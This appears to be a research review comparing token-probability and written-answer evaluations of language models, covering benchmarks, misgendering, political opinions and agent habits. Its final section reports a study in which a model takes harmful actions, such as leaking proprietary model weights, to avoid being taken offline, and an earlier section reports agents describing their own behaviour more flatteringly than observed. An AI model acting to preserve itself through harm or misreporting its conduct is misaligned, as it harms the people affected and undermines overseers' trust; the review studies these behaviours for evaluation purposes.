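*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared three ways of measuring a model's answer: the probabilities of the option letters, the likelihood of each whole option, and a written reply. It covered ten models. Eight were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of three sizes of Llama 2, and the other two were the older LLaMA 1 7B and Vicuna 7B. The tests were MMLU, TruthfulQA (817 questions that tend to draw out false answers) and Belebele (reading comprehension).

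Llama 2 70B Chat's letter probabilities and written replies gave the same answer on 84.5% of MMLU questions. For LLaMA 1 7B, they matched on 25.2%, about the rate expected from two independent random guesses among four options. Agreement was mostly higher for instruction-tuned models than for their base versions, though not for Mistral 7B on MMLU.

The study does not report how well the readouts agree on model rankings, but its published accuracies are enough to calculate this. The figures below are Spearman correlations with the ranking by written replies, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

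On Belebele, ranking models by the likelihood of answer letters or of whole options gave nearly the same order as ranking them by written answers, with correlations of 0.99 for letters and 0.95 for whole options. On MMLU, the correlation was 0.96 for whole options and 0.77 for letters. The letter correlation was lower mainly because the two Mistral models ranked third and fourth by written answers but sixth and seventh by letter likelihood. On TruthfulQA, the correlation was 0.82 for letters and −0.05 for whole options. Llama 2 7B Chat ranked first of the ten models by written answers, with 60.5%, but ninth by whole-option likelihood, with 27.0%.

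These correlations are rough because they come from only ten models, six of them from one family. The TruthfulQA result is also fairly easy to explain, since whole-option likelihood barely separated the models and left little ranking to compare. All ten scored between 24.7% and 34.6%, and with 817 questions the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points. On MMLU, whole-option likelihood agreed with the written replies on fewer questions than letter likelihood did for every Llama 2 model, yet its ranking of the ten models was closer to the ranking from written replies. An evaluator therefore can't infer agreement on rankings from agreement on individual questions, or the reverse.

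Worked examples in the prompt can raise option mass. But when Lyu and colleagues added them to the likelihood prompt on the English part of Belebele, the likelihood-based answers of all four models they tested agreed less with the replies the models wrote without examples. The examples may well improve the score as a measure of what the model can do in that format, but most people who ask a chatbot a question don't include any.

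The study also compared benchmark scores with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see replies from two models and vote for the better one. For five models, it calculated how well the scores in each MMLU subject matched the ranking from these votes. The match was closest in subjects like world religions, politics and business, and weakest in ones like college mathematics, formal logic and college physics.

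This is suggestive at most, because with five models and 57 subjects, some very high and very low correlations will turn up by chance. The comparison also provides little evidence about probabilities versus written answers, because the benchmark scores came from all three readouts. It may show that a multiple-choice physics test measures something different from what voters reward, whichever readout is used.

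### Newer models

Many of the models in the 2024 studies were poor at following a requested format, and the mismatch was smaller in larger Llama 2 models. The problem has probably shrunk since then. For instance, Gemma 4 31B put almost all its next-token probability on the option letters when Geuter and colleagues used its chat format. If a model like this replies with a single letter and the evaluator uses greedy decoding, both methods give the same answer, the letter with the highest probability.

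Answer probabilities and written answers can still disagree when the model writes an explanation before its answer, as current models often do. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* forced responses to begin with each of the 20 most probable opening tokens for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B solved 96.66% of the problems with the most probable token (average probability 0.995) and 96.63% with the twentieth (about 0.0000003).

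The result was less clear for other models. For Qwen3.6-27B, the twentieth opener was about 260,000 times less probable than the first, but accuracy fell only from 96.39% to 90.13%. This was the largest drop among nine combinations of instruction-tuned model and dataset. In the base version of Gemma 4 31B, accuracy fell from 70.01% to 55.30%, so the choice of opener did matter before instruction tuning.

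These openers were words such as "First", "Let" and "To" rather than option letters, so the experiment doesn't test the letter readout directly. It does show that a very high first-token probability can reflect how a model tends to start a solution and be almost unrelated to whether the solution will be right. For the instruction-tuned Gemma model, that probability was 0.995.

The probability of the whole reply is more informative, but only for some comparisons. Zenn and Geiping found that likelier replies tend to be correct across the questions in a benchmark, and that this relationship was stronger where the model was more accurate. But for base models on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows formatting and other instructions, likelier replies were more often wrong. This is presumably because a reply that ignores an unusual instruction is often the more natural continuation for a model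 that has only learned to predict text.

### Loss and the quality of translations

Machine translation researchers ran into the ranking problem before chatbots arrived. They usually train a model to assign high probability to human translations, then judge it on the translations it writes. In *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation*, Lee, Tran and colleagues (2020) examined whether likelihood-based and generation-based measures rank models the same way. They compared the average log-likelihood of human reference translations with BLEU, which scores a model's translations from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences they share with the references.

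They compared three families of models on five language pairs, such as English to German. The first family, Transformers, writes one token at a time, as today's language models do. The other two first choose a set of hidden numbers that represent the translation, then write all the tokens of a sentence at once. One uses a simple Gaussian distribution over those numbers, and the other uses a more flexible distribution called a normalizing flow.

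Within a model family, log-likelihood and BLEU agreed well. They ranked the Transformers identically on all five language pairs. Across versions of a model saved during training on English to German, the correlation between the two measures was 0.93 for one Transformer, 0.83 for one Gaussian model and 0.68 for one flow model.

The agreement did not hold between families. The larger flow model had the best log-likelihood on every language pair but translated worse than any of the Transformers. On English to German, it had a log-likelihood of −1.23 and a BLEU score of 18.6. The smallest Transformer had the worst log-likelihood of the seven models, at −1.77, but a BLEU score of 24.5.

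The comparison between the two families that write all tokens at once is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. In the original training runs, the larger flow model had a better log-likelihood than the smaller Gaussian model on every language pair and a better BLEU score on four of the five. The order reversed only after distillation, which trained the models on a Transformer's translations instead of human ones.

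Distillation also turned the correlations across saved versions negative (−0.76 for the Transformer, −0.90 for the Gaussian model and −0.87 for the flow model). The smaller Gaussian model's BLEU score on English to German rose from 15.7 to 24.5, while its log-likelihood fell from −1.51 to −2.44. This is probably because the models were learning to translate in the Transformer's style, which made the human references less probable even as the translations improved.

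Lee and colleagues leave open why the families differ. They suggest that searching for a good output may be harder in some models than in others, so a model could assign high probability to good translations that the decoding procedure never finds. The contrast between families matters less for current language models, because most belong to the family that writes one token at a time. The distillation result is probably more relevant, because developers often train language models on text written by other models. Such training may improve a model's replies while increasing its loss on human text.

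OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) recommends comparing models from different developers by their perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it ranks models in the same order as the loss. On OpenAI's main evaluation text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8. Among these models, those with lower loss have also been much more capable.

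However, thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ on this measure, despite being released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came nearly entirely from training after the text-prediction stage, which the base model's loss doesn't reflect. thezvi also notes that differences in tokenizers and training data make scores from different developers hard to compare. Loss seems to be a good way to compare base models from a single developer, but a poor way to compare finished products.

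### Statements ranked by perplexity

The largest comparison of the two measures is *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026), which covers 95 open-weight models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. It uses 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, on subjects including science, general knowledge, health and reasoning. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, turned each answer option into a statement. For a question about what clouds form, each statement would begin "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" and end with one of the options.

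For the likelihood-based measure, they gave a model each statement without the question or the other options, and selected the one with the lowest perplexity. For the generation-based measure, they showed the model the question and all the options and told it to output only the letter of the correct one. They used greedy decoding with a maximum of 15 tokens, and extracted the answer with a program.

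As model size increased, accuracy from ranking statements rose slowly and levelled off well below the best prompted results. Instruction tuning made little difference to it. Prompted accuracy rose steeply, with each doubling in the number of parameters adding roughly the same number of points. Small models often did worse when prompted than when the researchers ranked their statements, while large models did much better when prompted.

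Bondielli and colleagues call the model size at which prompting becomes more accurate than statement ranking the break-even point. Instruction-tuned models reached it at a substantially smaller size than base models. The break-even point also varied between datasets. It was higher on SciQ, a set of science questions, than on OpenBookQA, because statement ranking was already 65% to 85% accurate on SciQ.

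Using the same questions and models, an evaluator who relied on statements would conclude that a model with 70 billion parameters is only slightly better than one with 7 billion, while an evaluator who relied on prompted answers would conclude that it is much better.

Part of the difference may arise because perplexity depends on the average loss per token. In an invented example, the words "The capital of Australia is" take up five tokens with a total loss of 10 nats. "Canberra" adds one token with a loss of 2.0, so the average is 12.0 / 6 = 2.00 nats. "Alice Springs" adds two tokens, with a loss of 3.5 for "Alice" and only 0.1 for "Springs", because hardly anything else follows "Alice" here. The average is then 13.6 / 7 = 1.94 nats. The false statement therefore has the lower perplexity, even though the model assigns "Canberra" about five times the probability of "Alice Springs". Different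 wordings of the same answer also compete for probability, which can affect the result.

The researchers had two models judge the statements for a sample of 900 questions. The judges found that 99% of the statements kept the original meaning, and one of them found that the statements for a question shared the same structure in 95% of cases. But the answers still differed in wording and length. For most models, the perplexities of the best and second-best statements were also nearly equal, so even a small effect of wording or length could easily change which statement was selected.

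In a control experiment on 51 of the models, the researchers used ordinary likelihood scoring, keeping the question and the list of options in the prompt and calculating the perplexity of each option as the continuation. Accuracy then rose with model size much as it did for prompted answers, with no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58). The gap therefore appears when the evaluator scores free-standing statements and largely disappears when the evaluator scores options in the context of the question, so it is not a general gap between likelihood and generation.

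The control doesn't make the two measures interchangeable. Its scores correlated at only 0.54 with prompted accuracy, so individual models could still rank quite differently even if the overall trends were alike. Finding no significant difference between the slopes is also weaker evidence than showing that they are equal, particularly with 51 models.

Bondielli and colleagues take their results as a sign that instruction tuning mainly improves a model's ability to turn diffuse preferences into an answer, rather than changing the preferences themselves. This explanation fits the data, but so do others. Unlike the control, the statements leave out the question and the other options, and their perplexity is computed over the whole sentence instead of just the answer. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences is responsible for the results.

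The findings also apply to a limited range of models and answers. The study set out to exclude reasoning models, which include many of the strongest current models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. However, its list of models includes two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The prompted answers were single letters rather than explanations, so the generation-based measure was about as close to an answer-token probability as such a measure can be.

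### When cheap likelihood scores track written answers

The best evidence for likelihood-based scores comes from Hangya and colleagues, who wanted to track a model's progress during training without generating long answers each time. They evaluated eight base models, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters each, at several stages of training. They used four benchmarks that normally require written answers: GSM8K, TriviaQA (trivia questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and HumanEvalPack (programming in six languages).

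They made two likelihood-based versions of each benchmark. In the first, the model chose between the correct answer and one or more wrong ones, by length-normalised probability. The prompt contained the question but not the options, and the model scored full answers rather than option letters. The wrong answers came from a language model, from other questions in the benchmark or, for programming, from slightly altered code. The second version used only the log-likelihood of the correct answer.

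The table compares both with the scores for written answers. "Over training" is the correlation across saved versions of the same model, averaged over the models, and "ranking" is the Spearman correlation between the two formats' rankings of the models.

| Benchmark | Choice of answers: over training | Choice of answers: ranking | Correct answer only: over training | Correct answer only: ranking |
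|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| HumanEvalPack | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.19 | −0.43 |

The choice between answers tracked performance on written answers well on all four benchmarks, even though the prompt didn't list the options. This suggests that the list didn't make the difference in the control by Bondielli and colleagues. Keeping the question in the prompt may be enough, but the models and datasets differ too much for a firm conclusion.

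The likelihood of the correct answer alone was an unreliable measure. On TriviaQA, it fell during training even as the models got better at writing the answer, and it ranked the models in almost the opposite order from their written answers. Hangya and colleagues don't have an explanation for the fall, but a correct answer can become less probable and still overtake the wrong answers if their probabilities fall further.

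GSM8K was the exception, apparently because its reference answers include the reasoning steps. When the researchers scored only the final number, the correlation over training fell from 0.81 to 0.13 and the ranking correlation from 0.90 to 0.50. Scoring only that number leaves out the many steps in a worked solution to which a better model should assign higher probability, so the likelihood is computed on very little text.

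Three things limit what the high correlations show. Models improve at most things during training, so two scores can rise together without measuring quite the same ability. The rankings use each model's average over all its saved versions, not its final performance. They also seem to be based on fewer than eight models. The study reports a p-value of 0.04 for a rank correlation of 0.90, which matches five data points; eight would give about 0.002.

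The substitute benchmark also has to be similar enough to the original. MMLU was a good substitute for TriviaQA, with a ranking correlation of 0.90. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was a poor substitute for SQuAD 2.0. Its ranking correlation was −0.30, although its scores rose over training in a similar way (correlation 0.79). BoolQ might therefore have been adequate for tracking a single model, but it would have misled someone choosing between models.

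The researchers don't recommend giving up written answers. They fitted a simple linear model to both kinds of score from the three previous saved versions of each language model, then used it to predict the next written score from the probability score. When the probability score was based on the choice between answers, the average error was at most 5.4 percentage points. The predictions ranked the models well on three of the benchmarks, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but only moderately well on GSM8K, where the correlation was 0.48. None of the models had instruction tuning, and the researchers left out safety-related tests because they considered models of this size too weak for them. The results are therefore good evidence for using probability scores to monitor the training of a small base model, but much weaker evidence for using them to compare how finished chatbots behave.

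## Do the two measures agree about bias, opinions and habits?

Bias, opinions and habits have no answer key, so evaluators have to decide what counts as evidence of them. This gives two measures more ways to disagree than on a multiple-choice test. One may compare probabilities while the other samples replies. They may set different tasks, such as completing a template sentence or writing a story. One may count more things than the other; for example, a reader can notice misgendering that a list of wrong pronouns misses. Most studies change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a disagreement.

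### Misgendering

The misgendering study by Subramonian and colleagues comes closest to changing only the measure. It takes three datasets, each designed for one kind of measure, and adapts each to work with the other as well. MISGENDERED consists of passages like the one about Aamari, which state a person's pronouns and later leave a blank for one. RUFF's passages also leave a blank, but they identify the person by occupation and show the pronoun in use instead of stating it ("The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full"). TANGO gives the model an opening about a person to continue.

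To convert the first two, the researchers had the model write five 50-token continuations, starting just before the blank. In a second version, they filled the blank with the correct pronoun and had the model continue from the end of the passage. To convert TANGO in the other direction, they shortened the model's own continuation until it contained a single pronoun, made versions of it with "he", "she", "they" and "xe", and checked which version the model gave the highest probability.

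The study tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral. The conflict rate was 20.2% overall and 24.2% where the person's pronoun was "xe".

Agreement on about 80% of instances sounds fairly good. But two measures can agree this often without having anything to do with each other. Suppose each one finds the right pronoun in 90 of 100 sentences, and the errors fall independently:

| | Written pronoun right | Written pronoun wrong |
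|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood-based choice right** | 81 | 9 |
| **Likelihood-based choice wrong** | 9 | 1 |

The measures agree on 82 sentences. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no results, corrects for agreement that comes from both measures usually saying "right". With a, b, c and d for the four cells, read row by row, it is

(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

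Here the correlation is (81 × 1 − 9 × 9) / 900 = 0. If the cells were 41, 9, 9 and 41, the measures would still agree on 82 sentences, but the correlation would be 0.64. Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, gives the same values in both examples.

On MISGENDERED, the correlations across models and pronouns were mostly close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.18. One could not be calculated because the likelihood-based measure marked Mixtral 8x22B correct on every "xe" sentence. On RUFF, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.24. Raw agreement on RUFF tended to be lowest for "they", but the correlations for "they" were generally higher than for the other pronouns. Evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which pronouns the measures agree on most, depending on which statistic they report.

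Some of the missing correlation may be sampling noise, because the calculation uses only the first of the five continuations. If a model misgendered people in 10% of its continuations regardless of the sentence, no likelihood-based result could predict which sentences' first continuations would misgender someone. But noise doesn't seem to explain everything. Subramonian and colleagues also calculated, for each instance, the share of continuations that contradicted the likelihood-based result, and fitted a curve to these shares for each model and pronoun. For the Llama models on MISGENDERED, the curves were concentrated near 0 and 1, which suggests that nearly all the continuations of some sentences contradicted the likelihood-based result.

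The study also uses these curves to compare models. On MISGENDERED and RUFF, the curves were similar within a model family, regardless of size, except for "xe", which behaved differently from the other pronouns. The researchers suggest that training data and architecture may matter more than size, though two sizes per family is weak evidence. On TANGO, the curves did not cluster by family. The study describes how the measures disagree for each model but doesn't rank the models on each measure, so it doesn't show whether an evaluator's choice of model would depend on the measure used.

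TANGO gave much higher correlations, between 0.40 and 0.76. One explanation is that the model itself wrote the text around the pronoun, whereas it would hardly ever produce the template sentences in the other two datasets. But the method also creates some of the agreement, because the likelihood-based measure scores the same sentence the model generated. Once the model has written "she", the rest of its sentence may well fit "she" better than "they".

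### What pronoun counts miss

Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations from MISGENDERED and RUFF and labelled each as using the correct pronoun throughout, misgendering the person, or using no pronoun for them. They agreed on 96% of the 200 continuations that both labelled. The automatic rule, which is based only on the first pronoun, often had lower agreement with the human labels.

The rule missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text, and it wrongly counted "them" as misgendering a dietitian when the word referred to things people had written down. It also counts avoiding pronouns as correct. Llama 3.1 70B often avoided pronouns for people who use "xe", although it wrote the other pronouns correctly. One continuation that contained only the numbers 2 to 18 would also pass.

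Counting pronouns misses other problems. For example, some models wrote that Elizabeth is a girl after reading that Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his. The researchers recorded such gendered words separately and found them more often with the names in MISGENDERED than with the occupations in RUFF. They caution that whether a word misgenders someone depends on the person and the context.

The 20.2% figure therefore reflects the change of readout, the effect of the words after the blank, and errors in the first-pronoun rule. A broader definition of misgendering would change the generation-based score again, but not the likelihood-based score, which compares only four pronouns.

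### Gender bias in templates, stories and salary advice

The task can matter more than whether a measure uses likelihoods or generated text. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared "trick tests", which use short artificial sentences, with three realistic writing tasks. They covered 40 occupations and seven instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama 2 family and four from Google's Flan-PaLM.

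Both trick tests used probabilities. One compared the total probability the model gave to male and female next words after a phrase such as "accountant is". The other checked whether the model was better at identifying whom a pronoun referred to when the right answer fitted the stereotype, using sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". In the writing tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the occupation, short profiles of a software user, and paragraphs for people learning English. The researchers labelled each text male or female by the majority of its pronouns and dropped texts that had none.

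They calculated three scores. Neutrality is the average absolute gap between the male and female shares for each occupation, and skew is the average gap with its sign kept. If a model makes 90% of accountants male and 90% of nurses female, its neutrality score is 0.8, which indicates strong bias, but its skew is 0 because the two gaps cancel. The third score measures how closely the results follow stereotypes.

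Of the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter version was the least biased on all three scores in the trick tests, but in only two of the nine combinations of score and writing task. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The comparison is small and the nine results aren't independent, so there could still be a modest relationship between the trick tests and the writing tasks. The results for the Flan-PaLM models were similar, though.

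The writing tasks also disagreed with each other, even though all three used the same readout and the same pronoun count. This suggests that the task is a major cause of the disagreement. Lum and colleagues note that an evaluator running the "accountant is" test could sample the next word many times instead of reading its probability, and would eventually get the same score. Switching to samples would therefore not make the test any better at predicting bias in bedtime stories.

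Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, compared readouts on the same task, though only for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They told the model it was, for example, female or Hispanic, and gave it 1,800 questions from the knowledge test MMLU. In one version, the model wrote the letter of its answer. In the other, the researchers inserted each letter in turn and selected the one that gave the highest average log-likelihood.

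Scores varied less with likelihoods (average standard deviation 0.013) than with written answers (0.020), and the gaps between personas were smaller. Only one pair of personas differed significantly, and only with written answers. The researchers take this as evidence that likelihoods are more stable, which seems right for this test. But there was little bias to detect, so the comparison can't show which measure would detect it better.

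The choice of task had a much larger effect in their main experiments, which all used written answers from four other models. On MMLU, only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas were significant, and 2 after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the models instead graded a user's answer, they accepted answers, including wrong ones, more often from women than from men in every significant comparison. When the user asked what salary to request in a job interview, 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) were significant, and some models suggested substantially less for women.

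These percentages aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different statistical tests and sample sizes. The MMLU prompt also assigned the persona to the model, while the other two assigned it to the user. Even so, someone who had run only MMLU would have concluded that personas hardly matter, and changing the readout would not have corrected that conclusion.

### Opinions and preferences

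*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the task alone can change a model's apparent opinions. It used the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with 62 propositions and offers no neutral option. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

When the prompt listed the options but didn't insist on a choice, Zephyr 7B and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. The most compliant of the ten models, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 contained arguments for both sides, which rescaled option probabilities would not have shown.

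The researchers then focused on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, two models that would answer when pressed. They worded each prompt ten ways and compared multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones, such as a blog post that had to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in the open-ended one, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

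Both formats used text generated at temperature zero, so the readout can't explain the reversals. Labelling errors probably don't explain them either, since the model that classified the open-ended answers matched human labels at least 99% of the time. The one-way pattern suggests that the multiple-choice format pushed these models towards agreement, or that the open-ended one pushed them towards disagreement. In the multiple-choice format, GPT-3.5 also gave contradictory answers to 23 of the propositions depending on whether the prompt asked for its "view", its "thoughts" or something similar.

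*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models, but accepts that it misses what a model would say in open-ended answers. The two positions are partly compatible. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, although their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The test may therefore be adequate for placing models roughly, but not for measuring small differences between them.

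Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents can ask for one answer many times or ask for a whole distribution. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared the two methods by asking Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly. When asked 300 times for a single destination at temperature 1, the model named Chicago O'Hare in 97% of its replies and Chicago Midway in the rest. When asked to write down probabilities for 300 airports, it spread them over 34 destinations, and the top five together received only 46%.

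Huang and colleagues prefer the written distribution because single choices miss much of the variety. This makes sense for simulating a population of travellers. But the 97% is the better estimate of what the model will recommend, since the written percentages are generated text and needn't match the probabilities from which the model samples. The study didn't measure token probabilities, which would have taken 300 to 900 runs of the network for each distribution. For a single-choice prompt, token probabilities should agree with the sampled choices at temperature 1, not with the written percentages.

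The difference between the two methods was also large compared with other effects in the study. The researchers measured it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69 in natural-log units. Converted to those units, the difference was about 0.42 at temperature 1. Changing details of the prompt, such as the traveller's age, changed the written distribution by at most 0.33, and switching between sizes of Llama changed it by 0.37 to 0.50. However, the study compared the two methods on only one model and one departure airport.

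### Habits of agents

For habits, the most direct comparison is *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which examines how AI agents carry out everyday tasks such as planning a trip. It describes behaviour on 23 dimensions, including when an agent asks the user questions and whether it admits mistakes. Each dimension has three to five labels, not counting "not applicable". The researchers ran 18 models three times on each of 86 tasks, with another model playing the user. A judge model labelled the full record of each run and matched the majority human label in 83.5% of cases.

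They then tried two ways to get the same profile that used fewer resources. For 14 of the models, they asked a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with the options shuffled, and told the model to report what it usually does rather than what an ideal assistant would do. For four open-weight models, they also asked the question without options and calculated the average log-probability per token of each label's full definition.

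The table gives the share of dimensions on which the most common or most probable label was the same, for the four models that went through all three procedures.

| Comparison | Same top label |
|---|---|
| Self-description and observed behaviour | 45.7% |
| Log-probabilities and observed behaviour | 28.3% |
| Log-probabilities and self-description | 33.7% |

Across all 14 models, self-descriptions matched behaviour on 50.9% of the dimensions. Song and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 33.3%, which takes ten random answers per question and gives credit for ties. The log-probability method selects only one label, so a fairer baseline for it is a single random pick, which would match about 25% of the time given the number of labels. The method's match rate of 28.3% is only slightly higher than that.

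The log-probability result also depended heavily on length. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them selected the same label on only 30.4% of the dimensions, so an evaluator who used sums would have found mostly different habits in the same four models.

Self-descriptions were better, but they contained little information about the individual model. A model's description of itself matched its own behaviour on 50.9% of the dimensions and the other 13 models' behaviour on 48.7%. Some descriptions were much more flattering than the behaviour. Models said that they explicitly admit mistakes in 96.4% of their answers, but did so in only 22.9% of the cases where the label applied. However, they also often reported that they fail to check their results.

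A second statistic, the overlap between two distributions of labels on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a different impression. It averages 0.479 for self-descriptions, less than the 0.581 expected from random answers, largely because models gave nearly the same answer every time while their behaviour varied. Suppose an agent shows three behaviours in 60%, 30% and 10% of its runs. A self-description that always names the first has an overlap of 0.60, but one that picks evenly among the three has an overlap of 0.73, even though it contains no information. The log-probability method scored higher than self-description on this statistic for the four models (0.492 against 0.434), probably because its distributions were more spread out.

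Unstable behaviour is unlikely to be the main reason for the mismatches. When the researchers built two profiles of each model from separate halves of the tasks, they could match a profile to the right model 89.9% of the time. The models have fairly consistent habits, but neither questionnaire recovered them reliably.

The study doesn't show that using probabilities caused the low agreement, because the task changed as well. The log-probability method prompted the model for a general description of an assistant, whereas the observed profiles came from agents with search tools, code execution and a user who replied. The method also scored definitions such as "Uses no emoji or ornamental glyphs", which an agent would hardly ever write while planning a trip. A more direct test would stop an agent partway through a task and compare the probability that it asks a question next with how often it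 does.

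## Does a choice read from one token predict what the model then does?

A choice read from one token can predict the model's action almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on what comes between the token and the action. The most detailed evidence is from Jaipersaud and Creager, who gave a model the same decisions in several forms, from a one-letter answer to a simulated office mailbox. In each decision, the model can preserve a goal assigned by the prompt only by taking a harmful action. In one example, it can avoid ten minutes offline only by sending proprietary model weights to an outsider.

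The experiment covered 252 conflicts, made by combining 14 goals with 18 harms, but only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This older open-weight model doesn't reason at length before it answers, so the figures may not hold for current agents.

### Two factors behind a harmful-action rate

Jaipersaud and Creager use two kinds of measure, which they call the logit view and the sampling view. In the logit view, the letters A and B stand for the harmful action and refusal, and the measure uses the model's rescaled probabilities for those two answer tokens. In the sampling view, the model writes a response or calls a tool. A judge labels the result R if the model takes the harmful action, C if it refuses and accepts losing the goal, and O otherwise, for instance if it passes the decision to someone else or chooses a harmless alternative.

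Let L_R, L_C and L_O be the probabilities of the three labels, which sum to one. A response resolves the conflict if its label is R or C. The share of responses that resolve the conflict is L_R + L_C, and the harmful share of those is L_R / (L_R + L_C). Multiplying the two gives L_R, so

harmful-action rate = share of responses that resolve the conflict × harmful share of those.

This simple algebra separates cases that look the same in a safety report. Suppose two agents each take the harmful action in 3% of runs. One resolves every conflict and refuses 97% of the time. The other resolves only 4% of conflicts, but takes the harmful action in three quarters of those. The second agent could become much more dangerous if it got better at finding the relevant facts.

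In the logit view, the share of responses that resolve the conflict is always 1, whatever the option mass, because rescaling leaves out O.

### A letter followed by a tool call

Jaipersaud and Creager tested whether the letter predicts an action in two stages. The model first answers with A or B. A new message then tells it to act by calling one of two tools, one that carries out the harm and one that declines it. The message says the model may act in line with its earlier answer or reconsider.

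The researchers would learn little about what follows a rarely picked letter by sampling alone, so they also inserted each letter into otherwise identical transcripts. The model made the harmful tool call in 2,483 of 2,520 responses (98.5%) after an inserted letter for the harmful option, and in 71 of 2,520 (2.8%) after an inserted letter for refusal. Adjusting for the wording and order of the prompts changes these figures to 98.1% and 3.4%.

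The overall rate follows from adding the two routes to a harmful action. If w is the probability that the model picks the harmful letter, the rate is

(1 − w) × 0.034 + w × 0.981 = 0.034 + 0.947w.

With w = 0.5, for example, the predicted rate is 0.51. In 30 runs of the conflict about model weights, the model sampled the harmful letter 24 times, and its action matched its letter every time.

This match is very close, but the evidence is narrow because the letter is already in the transcript when the model acts. The experiment therefore tests whether the model follows through on an answer it appears to have given. The model followed inserted letters even when it would hardly ever have chosen them. Allowing the two constants to vary with the strength of the original preference and the type of goal and harm barely improved the predictions, reducing the average error (log loss) by 0.013 nats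 per response, compared with 0.592 for the two constants alone. The action therefore seems to depend mostly on the letter in the transcript, and very little on how strongly the model had favoured it. Having the model act without answering first would better test whether a separate one-token question predicts behaviour, but the experiment doesn't include this condition.

A choice read from one token is more directly useful when the letter is part of the real task. *Social Priors* (2026) reports showing a model two tasks and telling it to write A or B on the first line, then complete the task it chose. The choice is read from the first-token probabilities. The model would write the letter before doing the work anyway, so measuring the choice doesn't require an extra question.

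### Adding a story, free text and tools

Jaipersaud and Creager next wrote short fictional scenarios for 94 of the conflicts. In the scenario about model weights, an accreditation panel must receive a restricted file by 16:30 or it will take the model offline. The model still had to answer with a letter, so they could compare its logit margin (the logit of the harmful letter minus that of the refusal letter) with and without the scenario.

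The fitted relationship was

margin with story = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin without story.

If the model was evenly split on a conflict without the story, this equation gives a probability of about 0.05% for the harmful letter with the story. The shift was roughly the same size for all conflicts, so it mostly preserved their order (rank correlation 0.69). The short prompt could therefore help an evaluator decide which conflicts to examine first, but it would badly overestimate how often the model picks the harmful letter when the story is included.

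The researchers then kept the scenarios and changed how the model had to respond. The table also includes three mailbox versions, explained in the next part. The first two figures in each of the last two rows come from the differences the study reports.

| How the model responds | Resolves the conflict | Harmful share of those | Harmful-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, read from probabilities | 1 (by construction) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
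| One sentence | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 |
| One tool call | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 |
| Mailbox, messages open, harmful action named | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 |
| Mailbox, messages open | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 |

The model took the harmful action about twice as often with a tool call as the letter probabilities implied. Slightly fewer of the tool calls resolved the conflict, so the increase came entirely from a larger harmful share among those that did. For the conflict about model weights, the probability of the harmful letter was 0.84 without the story and below 0.001 with it. In the same scenario, the model chose the harmful action in all ten written sentences and all ten tool calls.

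The wording of the prompts probably explains part of this, because changing the response format also changed how visible the harm and the option to refuse were. The letter version describes the action as a transfer of proprietary weights to an "unauthorized outside party". The sentence version doesn't describe it that way at the point of decision, and the model wrote that it would send the "Orion checkpoint bundle" to the panel's evidence mailbox. The scenario contains the facts that make this harmful, but the model has to connect them. The sentence version also invites the model to refuse or escalate, whereas the tool version offers these only as settings of a tool that finishes the task.

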